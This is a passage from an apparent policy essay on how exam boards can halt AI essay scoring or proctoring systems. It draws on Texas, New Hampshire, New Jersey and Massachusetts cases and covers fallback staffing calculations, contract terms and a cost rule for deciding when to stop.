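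Ofqual had already calculated the grades before results day, so it must have been able to count how many it had lowered. Only the public reaction changed in the four days that followed, and by then some students had already lost university places. The fallback also had a drawback, because teachers' grades were much more generous. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

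Gibson (2024), in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, reports that New Hampshire planned one year of human scoring because its engine had no training on the new questions. The engine had marked most of the state's essays for at least five years, with 15–25% going to people. The state would then use the human marks to train the engine for later years. Any board can likewise refuse to use an engine on a type of question until someone has tested it on that type.

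No exam body appears to have publicly suspended AI scoring or proctoring over its accuracy in 2025 or 2026. Texas kept its scoring engine even though requests to rescore written answers on its reading exams rose from 21,620 in 2025 to 64,489 in spring 2026. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports that the state raised more than 13,300 scores as a result.

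### Why stop rights go unused

Exam bodies often adopt AI scoring to get results out sooner. Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Machine Scoring Questions and Answers* (2026) lists quicker results among the advantages of machine scoring, and Massachusetts DESE's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019) gave the same reason for investigating it. Once schools and universities have planned around the earlier date, stopping the system means they get results later than promised. The official who stops it will have to explain an obvious delay, while the harm from wrong marks may never be noticed.

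A contract can make it harder to stop an AI scoring system. ClassCloud reports that New Jersey's new tests depend on a two-year, $58.7 million contract with Cambium, whose engine was expected to score about 75% of responses. Another company handles the hand scoring. If such a contract doesn't say who pays for extra human marking, the state and its suppliers may have to negotiate this during an emergency. The supplier may also hold the data needed to justify a halt. Education Week (2003) described a report that called the testing industry "shrouded in secrecy", though a manager at one publisher disputed this.

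Many boards also have too few trained markers to take over. A spokesperson for the Texas Education Agency told reporters that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people and delay results. If the agency still employs about 2,000 scorers, as it expected to in 2024, it would need another 6,000 to 8,000. An official who knows that the extra markers aren't available may see no point in stopping the engine.

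Finally, staff may not know how bad the figures must get before they should intervene. The Texas Education Agency describes daily monitoring of its engine and human scorers but gives no level at which someone must intervene. Suppose a manager sees agreement fall to 62% two days before results are due. Without an agreed limit, the manager can blame a difficult question or a weak group of human scorers, and will be more tempted to do so as the deadline approaches.

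### Preparing a fallback

A board can estimate how many examiners it would need if the engine failed. If 50,000 answers are left and each takes five minutes to mark, marking them by hand will take about 4,167 hours. One hundred examiners who each mark for six hours a day would finish in seven days. If results are due in four days, the board needs 174 examiners. Otherwise, it must choose the 28,800 answers that most need a human mark, since 100 examiners can mark only that many in four days.

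Those examiners must already be qualified on the questions, and they need to mark regularly to keep their skill. Massachusetts has a fallback in grade 10, where a person already scores every essay, but in grades 3 to 8 it would have to find people to mark nine-tenths of them.

Before marking begins, the board also needs:

- a named official and a deputy whom staff can reach throughout marking
- written limits for stopping and a separate test for restarting
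- software that can send answers to people when the engine is off
- a contract that obliges the supplier to stop on request, hand over answers and logs, and accept agreed terms for the extra cost
- an arrangement with universities or employers for late results

A rehearsal can show whether these arrangements work. On an ordinary marking day, someone could raise a practice alarm without warning and have the official stop the engine on one question. Staff would time how long machine marks took to stop entering the results system and how long the first reserve examiner took to receive an answer to mark. This could reveal problems before they do harm, such as the official needing a password from a supplier whose office is closed. For AI proctoring, staff should switch off a detector during a mock exam and check that candidates can continue.

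### The cost of a mistaken halt

A board that stops a healthy engine delays results for nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *L* the harm from releasing the wrong results, and *D* the harm from delay. The delay causes harm whether or not the fault is real, but it prevents *L* only if the fault is real. A halt is therefore worthwhile when:

*p* > *D*/*L*

If releasing faulty marks would seriously harm 300 candidates, and a two-day delay would do similar harm to 15 who miss a deadline, the board should stop the system once it thinks there is more than a 5% chance of a real fault. In practice, the harms are hard to compare, and a halt may not prevent all the damage.

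*D* should also include any errors that the fallback introduces. When Texas raised a reading score in 2026, a person had given the original score in 42% of cases, though people review only about a quarter of the scores. The state sends them many of the difficult answers, so this does not show that they are worse than the engine. But replacing the engine with hurried or inexperienced markers could leave candidates with less accurate results. Switching off a detector by mistake may let some cheating go unnoticed.

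Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to start ignoring alarms. A board can limit this risk by looking for faults early and starting with the narrowest hold that contains the suspected fault. Holding one question for an afternoon causes little disruption when results are weeks away. In Massachusetts, the teacher's report came about ten weeks before the official results, which left time to investigate and rescore. If it had come the night before publication, officials would have had to choose between a public delay and marks they had reason to doubt.
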